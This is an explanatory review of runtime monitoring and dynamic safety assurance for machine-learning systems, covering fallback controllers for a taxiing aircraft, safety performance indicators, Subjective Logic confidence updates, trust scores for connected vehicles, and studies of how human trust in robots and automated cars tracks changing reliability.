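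WATCH also tries to ignore harmless changes by reweighting the old cases. In the paper's example, a sepsis model starts to see more young adults, who were well represented in its training data and whose risk is easier to predict. This change needs no alarm, but a much older population or a new microbe that is especially severe in children might. A second gambler bets only on the inputs. If the first gambler wins and the second does not, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, which is called concept shift.

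### True outcomes often arrive late

WATCH and adaptive conformal prediction both need the true outcomes to measure prediction error. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that ordinary performance monitoring mostly compares predictions with actual outcomes, so it needs them too.

If the Veterans Health Administration's model of 90-day hospitalisations and deaths became less accurate on 1 January, full results for that day's patients would not be available until April. Using only the outcomes known so far would distort the estimate of the model's accuracy, because the hospital can count a first-week death immediately but must wait 90 days to confirm that a patient was neither hospitalised nor died.

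Sometimes the outcome never becomes clear. If a sepsis alarm prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alarm may have been false or the treatment may have worked. If a camera system misses something and no accident follows, there may be no record of the error.

Engineers can get labels sooner by paying people to label a sample of images. That works well for common errors. But if a detector fails on one image in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only one failure on average. Engineers use tests on inputs and uncertainty, despite their false alarms, because these tests don't need outcomes.

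### Letting a simpler controller take over

A monitor is useful only if the system can respond to its warnings. Runtime assurance pairs a learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The learned controller normally runs the system, but a switch hands control to the simpler one when the monitor detects a problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, for robots and vehicles that use large AI models.

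The idea also applies to systems without machine learning. Some military aircraft have a system that tracks their position relative to the ground and takes over from the pilot if a crash is imminent. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites it as a successful example of monitoring a human.

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) of Collins Aerospace applied runtime assurance to a taxiing aircraft, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images so that the aircraft could steer along it. For safety, the aircraft had to stay on the pavement and avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

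Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the neural network:

- The GPS monitor calculated it from the aircraft's measured velocity. This was the preferred estimate.
- The computer vision monitor looked for the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it could correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor calculated the distance from the aircraft's acceleration when neither of the others was available.

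The inertial monitor was the last choice because its position estimate becomes inaccurate quickly. A constant error of only 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration causes a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

The system used the monitor with the highest confidence to predict where the aircraft would end up. It then commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so it can prevent an unnecessary halt. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and the system used its result in deciding when the aircraft could return to normal after slowing or stopping.

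The researchers used a formal specification to generate the software that chose between monitors and issued commands, with a proof that the software followed the specification. The proof covers the decision rules but not the accuracy of the GPS receiver or the camera.

To test the design, the researchers deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and then used to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and used at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer did not report the number of runs or a failure rate, so the results show that the design can work but not how reliably. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* also describes a later flight demonstration with a neural network for avoiding other aircraft.

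The main safety check measured how far the aircraft was from the centreline, which is what matters for staying on the pavement, so it did not have to recognise afternoon light as unfamiliar. This avoids the problem that Guérin and colleagues identified, because the check can intervene when the network gets an ordinary image wrong and does not intervene when it handles a strange one well.

It could also make updates easier. The aviation standard that Cofer followed, ASTM F3269, is meant in the long term to let engineers change the complex part of an uncrewed aircraft without recertifying the whole vehicle. If the FAA accepts that the monitors and the backup keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, engineers can replace the network without reopening the safety approval.

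To detect that it has left its tested conditions, a system needs another way to measure the danger. GPS can show that an aircraft has drifted off its path, but not that a camera has missed a pedestrian. Cofer raised the open question of whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself, and for many vision tasks no simpler method works.

Engineers can sometimes check a system's estimates against known facts about the scene instead. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a landing system that estimates the positions of runway features and the uncertainty of each estimate. The system adapts a method for detecting faulty GPS signals to flag estimates that do not fit the runway's known shape. Pedestrians have no fixed shape to check against, and even on a runway,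 the check might miss an error that shifted all the features together.

### The fallback must be safe in the new conditions

The conditions that make the learned component fail may also make its backup fail. Glare in the taxiing network's camera, for example, could also hide the painted line from the computer vision monitor. Cofer's design reduces this risk by using GPS and inertial sensors, which do not depend on light.

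The fallback also relies on assumptions about the physical world. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 14 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 100 metres on ice. A monitor that triggers emergency braking 20 metres before an obstacle would therefore work on the dry road and fail on the ice, even if it detected the obstacle perfectly. To be safe on both surfaces, the monitor has to measure grip or assume the road is icy and brake much earlier than a dry road requires.

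Stopping is not always safe either. An aircraft that halts on a runway may be in the path of another about to land, which is one reason to avoid unnecessary stops. The nuclear inspection robot halts when radiation exceeds its higher limit, so it may remain in the most dangerous place it has found, and a person may have to retrieve it. Retracing its route might be safer, but only if its navigation still works.

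Aslansefat and colleagues suggest handing control to a person when a self-driving car's camera data no longer resemble its training data. The driver may need several seconds to understand the situation, and if fog caused the mismatch, it also makes it harder for the driver to see. A handover is therefore safe only if the car can stay safe until the driver is ready. If it can't do that in fog, it has to slow down or leave the road before the fog becomes too thick, so it needs a monitor that gives a warning well before that point.

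## How can confidence in a safety argument be updated during operation?

A runtime monitor can slow a car within seconds, but it does not revise the safety case that justified putting the car on the road. Suppose a monitor that used to trigger emergency braking once a month starts triggering it every day. Each stop may be safe, but the claim that the pedestrian detector is reliable now looks doubtful. Somebody has to notice the pattern and change the argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey of safety case practice that found this work largely manual, costly and prone to error.

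Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed connecting measurements from operation directly to the safety case. Engineers can then recalculate their confidence in a claim as evidence arrives, and change the argument or the system if confidence falls too far.

This departs from traditional practice, which *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes as static. Engineers establish enough confidence for approval and then rarely change the argument, because needing to change it later suggests that it was invalid from the start. That reasoning is fair if engineers overlooked something that already existed, such as school buses in Waymo's case, but less so if the world has changed. For example, an argument for using a sepsis alarm could have been sound in 2019 and unsound once Covid-19 patients filled the wards.

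### A running estimate for a taxiing aircraft

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculated confidence in one claim while an aircraft steered itself along a runway by camera, as in Cofer's fallback experiment. The claim was that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. The aircraft's neural network gave a single estimate of the distance from the centreline, with no margin of error.

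The researchers added a second model, which describes how the aircraft's true position depends on its previous position, the network's earlier estimates, the current camera image and an alarm for unfamiliar images. It divides the runway lengthwise into nine strips and gives the probability that the aircraft is in each one. The seven middle strips lie within 2 metres of the centreline, so the sum of their probabilities is the confidence in the claim. The model also predicts two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

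The software stopped accepting the claim if the model gave at least a 30% chance that the aircraft was outside the limit. The software used the model's output to choose whether to continue, slow down or stop. Engineers set the 30% threshold by judgement, to balance the danger of leaving the runway against the nuisance of frequent stops.

In a flight simulator, the second model helped most when the network was trained in clear weather and tested under an overcast sky. When the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line, the network's own estimate showed this only 1% of the time, compared with 99% for the second model. However, the second model also rejected the claim that the aircraft was within the limit in 20% of the cases where the claim was true. It made no errors in three other tests, but that should not be expected on a real runway. The researchers had built it from about 37,000 images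 from the same simulator.

Because the written argument exists to convince people, Asaadi and colleagues recommended revising it at fixed points between missions rather than having software rewrite it during a taxi run. A computer can still act on a changing number during the run.

### Tying a measurement to one claim

UL 4600, the safety case standard for self-driving vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For the claim that a car detects pedestrians in time, the SPI might be "no more than one late detection per 1,000 miles". Developers must record which version of the system produced the data, so that data from an old version is not mistaken for data from a new one.

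Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that the claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold, but can also be false when it doesn't. For example, a detector that often misses people in wheelchairs may still have a low overall rate of late detections because it encounters so few of them.

Some safety performance indicators (SPIs) count past harm, such as crashes. Others count events such as unexpected activations of a backup system, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not let a developer rely only on counts of past harm.

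A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, so engineers have to decide what to measure. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, suggest going through the argument piece by piece and asking what could happen in service to undermine each part. Their example is a self-driving car's object detector:

| What could undermine the argument | What to monitor | What triggers a review |
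|---|---|---|
| The detector does worse than in tests | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The car meets conditions missing from the tests | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test images |
| The camera has become inaccurate | Time since its last calibration | More than six months |
| The car runs software that nobody assessed | Software version | An unapproved version |

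The calibration date and software version are easy to check, but the 10% limit on missed pedestrians is harder to use. The limit can give an early warning because the detector in the example comfortably exceeded its safety requirement in tests. However, if a fleet normally has 100 misses in a given period, chance alone will produce 110 or more in about one period in six. The operator also has to find out about the misses, which may leave no record.

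After a trigger, the company works out which parts of the safety case are in doubt. It may restrict where or how fast the cars drive, or take them off the road. It may also answer the objection, for example by showing that another sensor detects the pedestrians that the camera misses. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also accept the answer that the conditions were unusual and unlikely to recur. Waymo's description of its construction zone incidents as "largely isolated" suggests that this answer is easy to abuse.

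*Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that some people consider confirmation bias an endemic weakness of assurance cases. Two practices offer some protection against it. *Assurance 2.0* recommends measuring how far each piece of evidence would also support the opposite claim, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that engineers who dismiss an objection record their reasons so that reviewers can check them.

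### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A violated SPI shows that something is wrong with a claim, but not how far confidence in it should fall. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd et al., 2026) proposes a way to calculate the drop using Subjective Logic, a branch of mathematics that distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

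In this system, an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. Belief $b$ is the weight of evidence that the claim is true, disbelief $d$ is the weight of evidence that it is false, and uncertainty $u$ is the weight not yet assigned to either. With $r$ observations in favour and $s$ against,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

The constant $W$, usually 2, sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. To turn an opinion into a single expected probability, engineers normally split the uncertainty equally between true and false:

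$$E=b+\tfrac12 u=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

With no observations, $E$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 1. After 50 observations in favour and 50 against, $E$ is still 0.5, but $u$ has dropped to about 0.02. A single probability would not distinguish having no evidence from having evenly balanced evidence.

Herd and Heinemann applied this to software that detects traffic cones, so that a car can recognise motorway construction sites. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas give an opinion of $b=0.956$, $d=0.043$ and $u=0.001$. The researchers then added some uncertainty by hand, because the test data might not represent real roads well.

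During operation, the SPI looks at each camera frame. If the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, the frame counts as a violation. The monitor groups frames into windows of ten and forms an opinion from each window. Take a window with eight good frames and two violations:

$$b=\frac{8}{12}=0.667,\qquad d=\frac{2}{12}=0.167,\qquad u=\frac{2}{12}=0.167.$$

The software then combines this opinion, $\omega^{\text{SPI}}$, with its existing opinion about the claim, $\omega$:

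$$\omega'=\neg\,\omega^{\text{SPI}}\;\boxtimes\;\left(\omega\oplus\omega^{\text{SPI}}\right).$$

The operation in brackets, $\oplus$, pools the old and new evidence, which reduces uncertainty. The symbol $\neg$ swaps belief and disbelief, turning the opinion that the SPI holds into an opinion that it has failed. In the example, the belief that it has failed is 0.167. The last operation, $\boxtimes$, uses that belief to move some of the claim's belief to disbelief without changing the uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) had developed this operation to represent objections to a safety argument. If a window has no violations, no belief moves to disbelief, and the new evidence strengthens the claim.

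In a driving simulator, confidence fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because something blocked the camera's view. It then slowly recovered. During a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. After a short night-time drive, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too few frames.

### Why not use ordinary Bayesian updating?

Herd and Heinemann wanted every violation to lower confidence at once. Ordinary Bayesian updating would just add the new counts to the old ones, and a long record of successes would swamp a few failures. If the ten frames in the example joined the design-time record, the expected reliability would go from

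$$\frac{2{,}335}{2{,}442}=0.9562\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{2{,}343}{2{,}452}=0.9555.$$

This calculation is only a rough illustration because it mixes cones with frames, but it shows how little effect ten observations have when added to 2,440. The detector would have to produce nearly 140 such windows in a row before its expected reliability fell below 90%.

The penalty has a much larger effect. Herd and Heinemann describe it as proportional to the belief that the SPI has failed. If the software moved exactly that share, the example window would shift a sixth of the claim's belief to disbelief, reducing belief from about 0.96 to 0.80. This is the same drop as if some 390 of the detector's earlier successes had turned out to be failures. Belief would recover only after about 870 windows without a violation. The extra uncertainty that the researchers added to the design-time opinion would speed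 up recovery.

A belief of 0.80 produced in this way works better as an alarm level, because it is no longer an ordinary probability. A fleet operator could, for example, call in a human reviewer when disbelief passes a set limit. Engineers can't use the 0.80 to calculate how often the car will crash, because it does not mean that the detector finds 80% of cones or that the claim has an 80% chance of being true. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour, which is another reason not to treat the number as more than an alarm level.

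A more conventional way to make the estimate react faster is to give the design-time record less weight. Suppose engineers decide that 2,440 cones in a test set count as only 50 on a real road. The same window then lowers the expected reliability from 0.94 to 0.92, and the result is still a probability. The engineers would have to justify the number 50, just as they would have to justify the size of the penalty in Herd and Heinemann's method.

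### Problems with the cone indicator

Because the method reacts to every violation, a badly chosen threshold can make the software keep lowering its confidence in a detector that has not changed. When only one cone is in view, a single miss makes the frame a violation. At the 4.3% miss rate measured in the design-time tests, about 36% of ten-frame windows would then contain at least one violation, assuming independent misses.

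An empty road causes the opposite error. The monitor counts a frame with no cones as a good frame, so if a car drove for hours without meeting a cone, confidence in its ability to detect them would steadily rise. The SPI also doesn't count false detections, so a detector that reported cones everywhere would never violate it. Engineers could fix these problems by leaving out empty frames and adding a second SPI for false detections.

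Herd and Heinemann assume that each window is independent of the one before. On a real road, a lorry can hide the cones for several windows in a row, and the software would count one obstruction as several separate pieces of evidence. They plan to model this dependence. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, which would prevent overreactions but slow the response, and they had moved away from Bayesian updating to respond faster.

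The most serious limit is that the method needs separate evidence of which cones were missed. In the simulator, the position of every cone was known, but a car on the road doesn't have that information. It might compare its camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, or with a map of planned roadworks, but each of these can also be wrong.

### Watching for a gradual rise in risk

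Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, used standard Bayesian updating to look for practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures to get more done. Nothing goes wrong, so they don't notice that the margin of safety is shrinking. Denney and Pai compare this to drivers keeping up with traffic that is moving faster than the speed limit.

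Their example, with invented numbers, is another taxiing aircraft. If the runway markings are hard to see, a backup should disengage the camera software. It worked in 24 of 32 tests during development. Denney and Pai describe what they know about its reliability with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Its two parameters are the numbers of successes and failures. In service, the operator lets the camera software stay engaged for longer, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. Over the next ten taxi runs, the backup fails four times. Adding the new counts gives

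$$\text{Beta}(24,8)\rightarrow\text{Beta}(30,12),$$

and the average estimate of its reliability falls from $24/32=0.75$ to $30/42=0.714$.

The four failures include runs in which the backup met the operator's relaxed rule but not the original one. Denney and Pai insist on keeping the original definition of a failure, because changing it each time the rule was relaxed would erase the evidence of the relaxation.

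They then put the new figure into a model of accident risk, along with the finding that the runway markings had been obscured more often than expected. Together, the two changes raise the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi runs, or 1.49 times the approved level. The risk stays in the same official category, so a regulator who looked only at the category would miss the increase. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the risk reaches about 24 in 100,000 and exceeds the safety target, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

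This estimate is less certain than the cone detector's and changes more with new data, because it starts from 32 tests instead of 2,440 cones. The drop in the backup's reliability is only about half a standard deviation, so four failures in ten runs may have been bad luck. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through the calculation, but their software currently passes only the average to the risk model, which makes the figure of 1.49 look more certain than it is.

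The safety performance indicator (SPI) for the backup allows at most two failures in ten runs. If the backup still worked 75% of the time, as it did in development, it would exceed that limit in about 47% of ten-run periods.

The result also depends on how engineers count successes. The example counts the six runs without a failure as successes. If the aircraft needed the backup only in the four runs where the backup failed, there were no successes in service, and the backup's estimated reliability is $24/36=0.667$. Engineers therefore have to record how often a safety measure was needed as well as how often it failed.

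Herd and Heinemann consider the two approaches complementary. An operator could use their score to decide whether to inspect a detector today, and Denney and Pai's estimate to judge whether the fleet still meets its safety target.

### Reopening part of the argument

If confidence in a claim falls far enough, engineers need new evidence for it. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework for the nuclear inspection robot, each claim can have a minimum confidence, such as 95%, and an estimate of how much work it would take to renew its evidence. If confidence falls below the minimum, the claim is reopened for review. After a software update or a persistent alarm, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then plan new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims based on the work required and each claim's importance for safety. A computer can easily repeat a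 mathematical check of the robot's control rules, while other claims may need a simulation or a manual review.

The researchers have built only the part that works before deployment. Whenever engineers change the list of properties that the robot must satisfy, the software repeats the probability calculations and rewrites the matching part of the argument. This keeps the argument from relying on out-of-date results, but the software doesn't check whether the mathematical model still matches the robot. If the model assumes a 1% chance of straying into a forbidden area on each move, but worn wheels have raised it to 5%, the software will keep producing the old answer until somebody measures the new figure.

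Operators of remote vehicles often already have a ground control system that receives data from the vehicles. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) propose connecting this system to the assurance case, so that the data can be used to update confidence in the safety argument.

### Trust scores between vehicles

A connected car may have to act on a message from a car it has had no previous contact with. Researchers have therefore developed "trust scores" for vehicles, although these estimate trustworthiness rather than trust.

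Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, studied a junction without traffic lights, where a roadside computer works out which cars each driverless car must give way to. An attacker could register fake cars and cause a traffic jam or a crash. The computer checks whether each car's reported movements are physically possible, whether it follows the rules of the junction, and whether the cars that should be able to see it actually report it. It then gives the car a score between 0 and 1:

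$$\tau=\frac{R}{R+P+h}.$$

Here $R$ is the evidence of good behaviour, $P$ is the evidence of bad behaviour, and $h$ is a constant that keeps a newcomer's score low. The formula is the same as the one for belief in Subjective Logic, except that old evidence fades by a fixed factor at every step and evidence of bad behaviour counts for much more than evidence of good behaviour.

Suppose evidence fades by 10% per step, $h$ is 1, and a car gains one unit of good evidence per step of good behaviour. After a long period of good behaviour, $R$ settles at 10 and the score at 0.91. If the car then commits a violation worth ten units, its score drops to 0.45, and it needs 19 more steps of good behaviour to get back above 0.8. Fading lets an honest car recover from a temporary sensor fault, but it also lets an attacker regain trust by behaving well for 19 steps and then try again.

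A car with a low score can still use the junction, but the roadside computer tells the cars that must give way to it to also keep a safe distance from the next trusted car ahead, in case the distrusted one does not exist. In simulations, this prevented collisions and eased traffic jams. Ahmad and colleagues assumed that the computer was trustworthy and that attackers would not try to crash into anyone.

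The trust score a car needs should depend on how others will use its messages. The EU research project CONNECT compares a vehicle's actual level of trust with the level required for the task. A car might slow down slightly after an ice warning from an unknown vehicle, but require much stronger evidence before pulling into a gap that the same vehicle reports as clear.

*Trust as a Field* (Islam and Agarwal, 2026) maps trust along a road by averaging the trust scores of nearby vehicles. In its simulations, one malicious car stuck in a traffic jam lowered the score of the surrounding road for as long as it stayed there, even though the other cars were fully trusted. Such a map could be used to warn drivers about a stretch of road, but it would be unfair to judge individual cars by it. The simulations also assumed that every vehicle's score was already known.

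### Who checks the monitors?

A dynamic safety case can show no problems because the system is safe or because nobody is measuring the right things. Ratiu and colleagues proposed eight indicators, called meta-SPIs, that check the other safety performance indicators (SPIs). One detects accidents that happened without any earlier warning from the SPIs on lower-level claims. If there are any, the company needs more or better SPIs. Another checks whether new violations arrive before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones. If they do, the company can no longer keep up and should take emergency measures right away.

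Other meta-SPIs measure whether the company's response worked. If violations continue after a fix or a restriction, the company should impose tighter limits or even ground the fleet. Waymo's freeway incidents would probably have met this condition, because they continued after the July software update. By this standard, Waymo should have restricted its freeway driving before California's regulator did.

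Some meta-SPIs reveal a gap in the SPIs only after serious harm. Suppose a fault that no SPI covers causes an average of one accident every ten million miles. In a fleet that drives a million miles a month, the first accident to expose the gap would happen after ten months on average. A near miss could expose it sooner, but only if the company's definition of a near miss includes that kind of event.

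Ratiu and colleagues describe their list as incomplete and have not yet tested whether it works in practice. Meta-SPIs also rely on the company's own logs and judgement of what counts as a violation. Outside checks, such as the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, do not have this weakness.

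## How do people adjust their reliance when reliability changes?

Engineers may lose confidence in a system while its users keep relying on it as before. Safety then depends on whether users notice that the system has become better or worse, and how quickly they change their behaviour.

Overtrust causes harm because people stop checking the system and miss its errors. In a fatal crash in May 2016, a Tesla Model S failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky, and the driver did not take over. Undertrust wastes the system's abilities, as when drivers keep control even though the automation would drive better overall (Kraus, 2019). Liebherr and colleagues add that people who distrust a system may micromanage it, which increases their workload.

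Which mistake costs more depends on the conditions. Suppose an AI adviser is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, while its user is right 80% of the time in both:

| Share of cases in fog | User always follows the AI | User never follows it | User follows it only in clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% right | 80% right | 88% right |
| 60% | 72% right | 80% right | 84% right |

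When fog is rare, undertrust costs eight percentage points and overtrust four. When fog is common, undertrust costs four and overtrust twelve.

Calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, gives the best result in both rows. But if the user's own accuracy also fell to 60% in fog, it would not matter there whether they relied on the system or themselves. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes the general point that calibration does not matter when the person and the machine do well and badly in the same situations.

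### The evacuation robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it fail. The 26 participants first followed a robot guide in an ordinary navigation task, and half of them saw it perform poorly. A few minutes later the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed the robot's directions to an exit.

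In small follow-up tests, the robot's failures were worse. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave through the safe entrance they had used.

All 13 participants who had seen the robot fail still followed it, but a group this small could miss exceptions. If a fifth of people would refuse to follow such a robot, about 5% of groups of 13 would include no one who refused. Some participants may also have assumed that researchers would not put them in real danger, so the experiment cannot show exactly what people would do in a burning building.

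In other circumstances, people do lose trust in robots that fail. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) found that trust fell significantly after a robot failed once in a navigation task. Computerworld (2016) reported that when the researchers removed the emergency from their experiments, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Urgency may therefore stop people from acting on what they have learned about a robot, which would make overtrust most likely in emergencies, where it is most dangerous.

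Better communication does not necessarily help people match their reliance to a system's reliability. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulated evacuation in which a robot directed people away from the crowd. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it gave explanations. Following it would help if it had found a better exit, but not if it was lost.

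### How fast does trust fall and recover?

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust and how often they switched between modes, but their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. People who can't separate the robot's mistakes from their own will find it hard to judge how reliable it is.

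In a follow-up experiment in 2013, Desai's team asked participants to report changes in their trust during each run. Early drops in reliability lowered trust sharply, but ratings taken only at the end of a run missed much of this loss. Trust also changed slowly, so it lagged behind the robot's behavior.

This timing matters because many deployed systems start well and get worse later. A sepsis alarm that worked well for a year may keep its good reputation for some time after its accuracy drops. A system that performs poorly in its first month may keep a bad reputation even if engineers soon fix it.

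In another experiment, people worked with an automated system for 300 trials. Trust started high and then declined among people whose system fell from 100% to 50% reliability, but it also declined among those whose system improved from 50% to 100%. Trust rose only in a later experiment, in which reliability increased from 70% to 100%. After a bad enough start, people may not notice an improvement or may not believe it will last.

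A sharp fall and a slow recovery can still be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks a system is either good, with a 1% failure rate, or bad, with a 10% failure rate. One failure makes the bad version ten times more likely relative to the good one. Each success favours the good version by a factor of only $0.99/0.90=1.1$, so the user needs

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.1}\approx 24$$

successes to cancel out a single failure. An experiment that finds asymmetric changes in trust has therefore not shown that people are irrational. The researchers would have to compare the changes with what the evidence justified.

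Evidence is mixed on whether trust recovers after a system fails. In one robot experiment, a success right after a failure raised people's view of the robot's reliability as much as a success with no failure before it. Liebherr and colleagues cite research in which users trusted a system even more after it recovered from a small, brief lapse, though not after a serious one. In a driving simulator, 60 people without experience of automated cars each encountered 15 situations in which the car had to recognise something. After several errors, they remained sceptical of the car's alerts, and their trust did not fully recover during the 18-minute drive.

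The kind of error also matters, but its effect isn't consistent. In that simulator, missed hazards damaged trust more than false alarms did, whereas Liebherr and colleagues cite a cybersecurity experiment in which false alarms did more damage. A missed obstacle frightens a passenger, but a missed cyberattack may go unnoticed, while a false alarm always interrupts someone's work. Designers can't predict how users will react from an overall error rate unless they also know which errors users see.

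According to the National Academies, when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust often splits into a high cluster and a low cluster. The average can then be misleading: if half a team trusts a robot at 90% and the other half at 10%, the average is 50%, but no one on the team has that level of trust. Training designed for the average user would suit neither group.

People do not always report a change in trust that shows in their behaviour. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes drivers who received take-over requests from an in-car assistant. When drivers had to ask for the reasons, they complied less often with an assistant that was right 67% of the time than with one that was always right, but their stated trust did not change. When the assistant gave its reasons at once, the difference in compliance disappeared, so the explanations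 may have made up for the assistant's unreliability.

### Does it help to display a system's confidence?

If users are slow to notice changes in reliability, designers can try to show them. In the driving-simulator study *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (*Accident Analysis & Prevention*), Lee and Pitts (2026) gave 20 drivers of a semi-autonomous car information about the system's confidence. This information was not always accurate. Drivers trusted the system more and made more correct decisions about taking over when the displayed confidence matched the system's actual reliability.

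The study is small, but its result exposes a problem for learned components, which can make wrong predictions with high confidence when conditions change, as the kidney disease model did in Boston. Displaying that model's confidence would have encouraged overtrust at the hospital where users most needed a warning.

In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2017) tested notifications with 34 volunteers in a moving simulator. The car issued a notification when its performance was below its best but still good enough for the automation to stay on. Fewer drivers responded late when the notifications perfectly matched the need to take over.

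When the notices matched poorly and drivers could not see why the car was starting to drift out of its lane, they were least likely to take over before the drift began. Some also responded later. The researchers called this a "cry wolf" effect. Drivers still judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, so designers would not have found the problem by relying on customer satisfaction.

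Displays can also change how people use a system without changing how much they say they trust it. In the 2013 experiment by Desai's team, showing people the robot's confidence changed when they used its autonomous mode but not how much they trusted it. This could be useful, since an operator who takes over at the right moments is safer regardless of how much trust they report.

Some displays show what a car has detected instead of a single confidence figure. In *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), drivers who could see what the car had detected switched the automation off less often and were no slower to respond when they had to take over. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Dikmen found that augmented-reality cues about the car's sensing helped drivers adjust their trust but brought no major safety benefit.

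A faulty display can also make people trust a system too little even when it works well. In a simulated driving study with 232 participants, wrong explanations lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability even though the driving was identical. The explanation therefore needs its own tests, especially if a separate program produces it.

### Recalibrating people and machines through feedback

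Liebherr and colleagues describe calibration as a continuing process in which both the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness can change. Designers can inform users about a system before they use it, explain its decisions while it runs, and exchange feedback with them afterwards. If engineers find a fault during testing, they can repair it, retrain part of the system or add a protective component around the system.

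The proposed system would also measure the user's trust and adapt to it. Questionnaires interrupt the task, so they work best before and after use. During use, designers can measure behaviour, such as how often someone follows advice, or physical signs, such as eye movements. The system would explain more to a user with low trust. As trust grew, it would explain less and the user would give up some control. If a system can't adapt in this way, its designers can at least state how experienced a user needs to be.

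Reducing explanations as trust grows is safe only if the growth is justified. Otherwise, someone who has started to rely on a deteriorating system would get less information about it when they need more. The system should therefore adjust its explanations to the gap between trust and trustworthiness, but engineers often cannot measure trustworthiness quickly enough to know the size of that gap.

Researchers often study calibration by comparing how much people trust a better and a worse system, which does not measure the gap between trust and actual reliability. Suppose users expect one system to be right 95% of the time and another 80%, when the true figures are 85% and 60%. They have ranked the systems correctly but overtrust both. Liebherr and colleagues also note that most research covers short interactions, so there is little evidence on how calibration develops over months of use.

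### Keeping trust "good enough"

A team can also change how much trust a task requires. Webb and Hunt's *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes "satisficing" trust, which means keeping trust good enough for the task. A slow rover might map an empty building by itself, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need close human control.

Before a mission, team members rate their trust in the robots and learn where the robots are likely to fail. They also agree on a concept of operations, which sets out who is responsible for what and when control changes hands. During the mission, software estimates trust from evidence such as how often people override a robot. It keeps separate estimates of how far people trust each robot and how far the robot should rely on those people.

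If trust does not suit the task, the team can repair it, lower it with a warning, or give humans more control so that the task requires less trust in the robot. The right choice depends on whether the robot deserves the trust that the task requires:

| | The robot deserves that much trust | The robot does not |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it too little for the task | Repair their trust | Give humans more control |
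| People trust it enough for the task | Carry on | Warn them and give humans more control |

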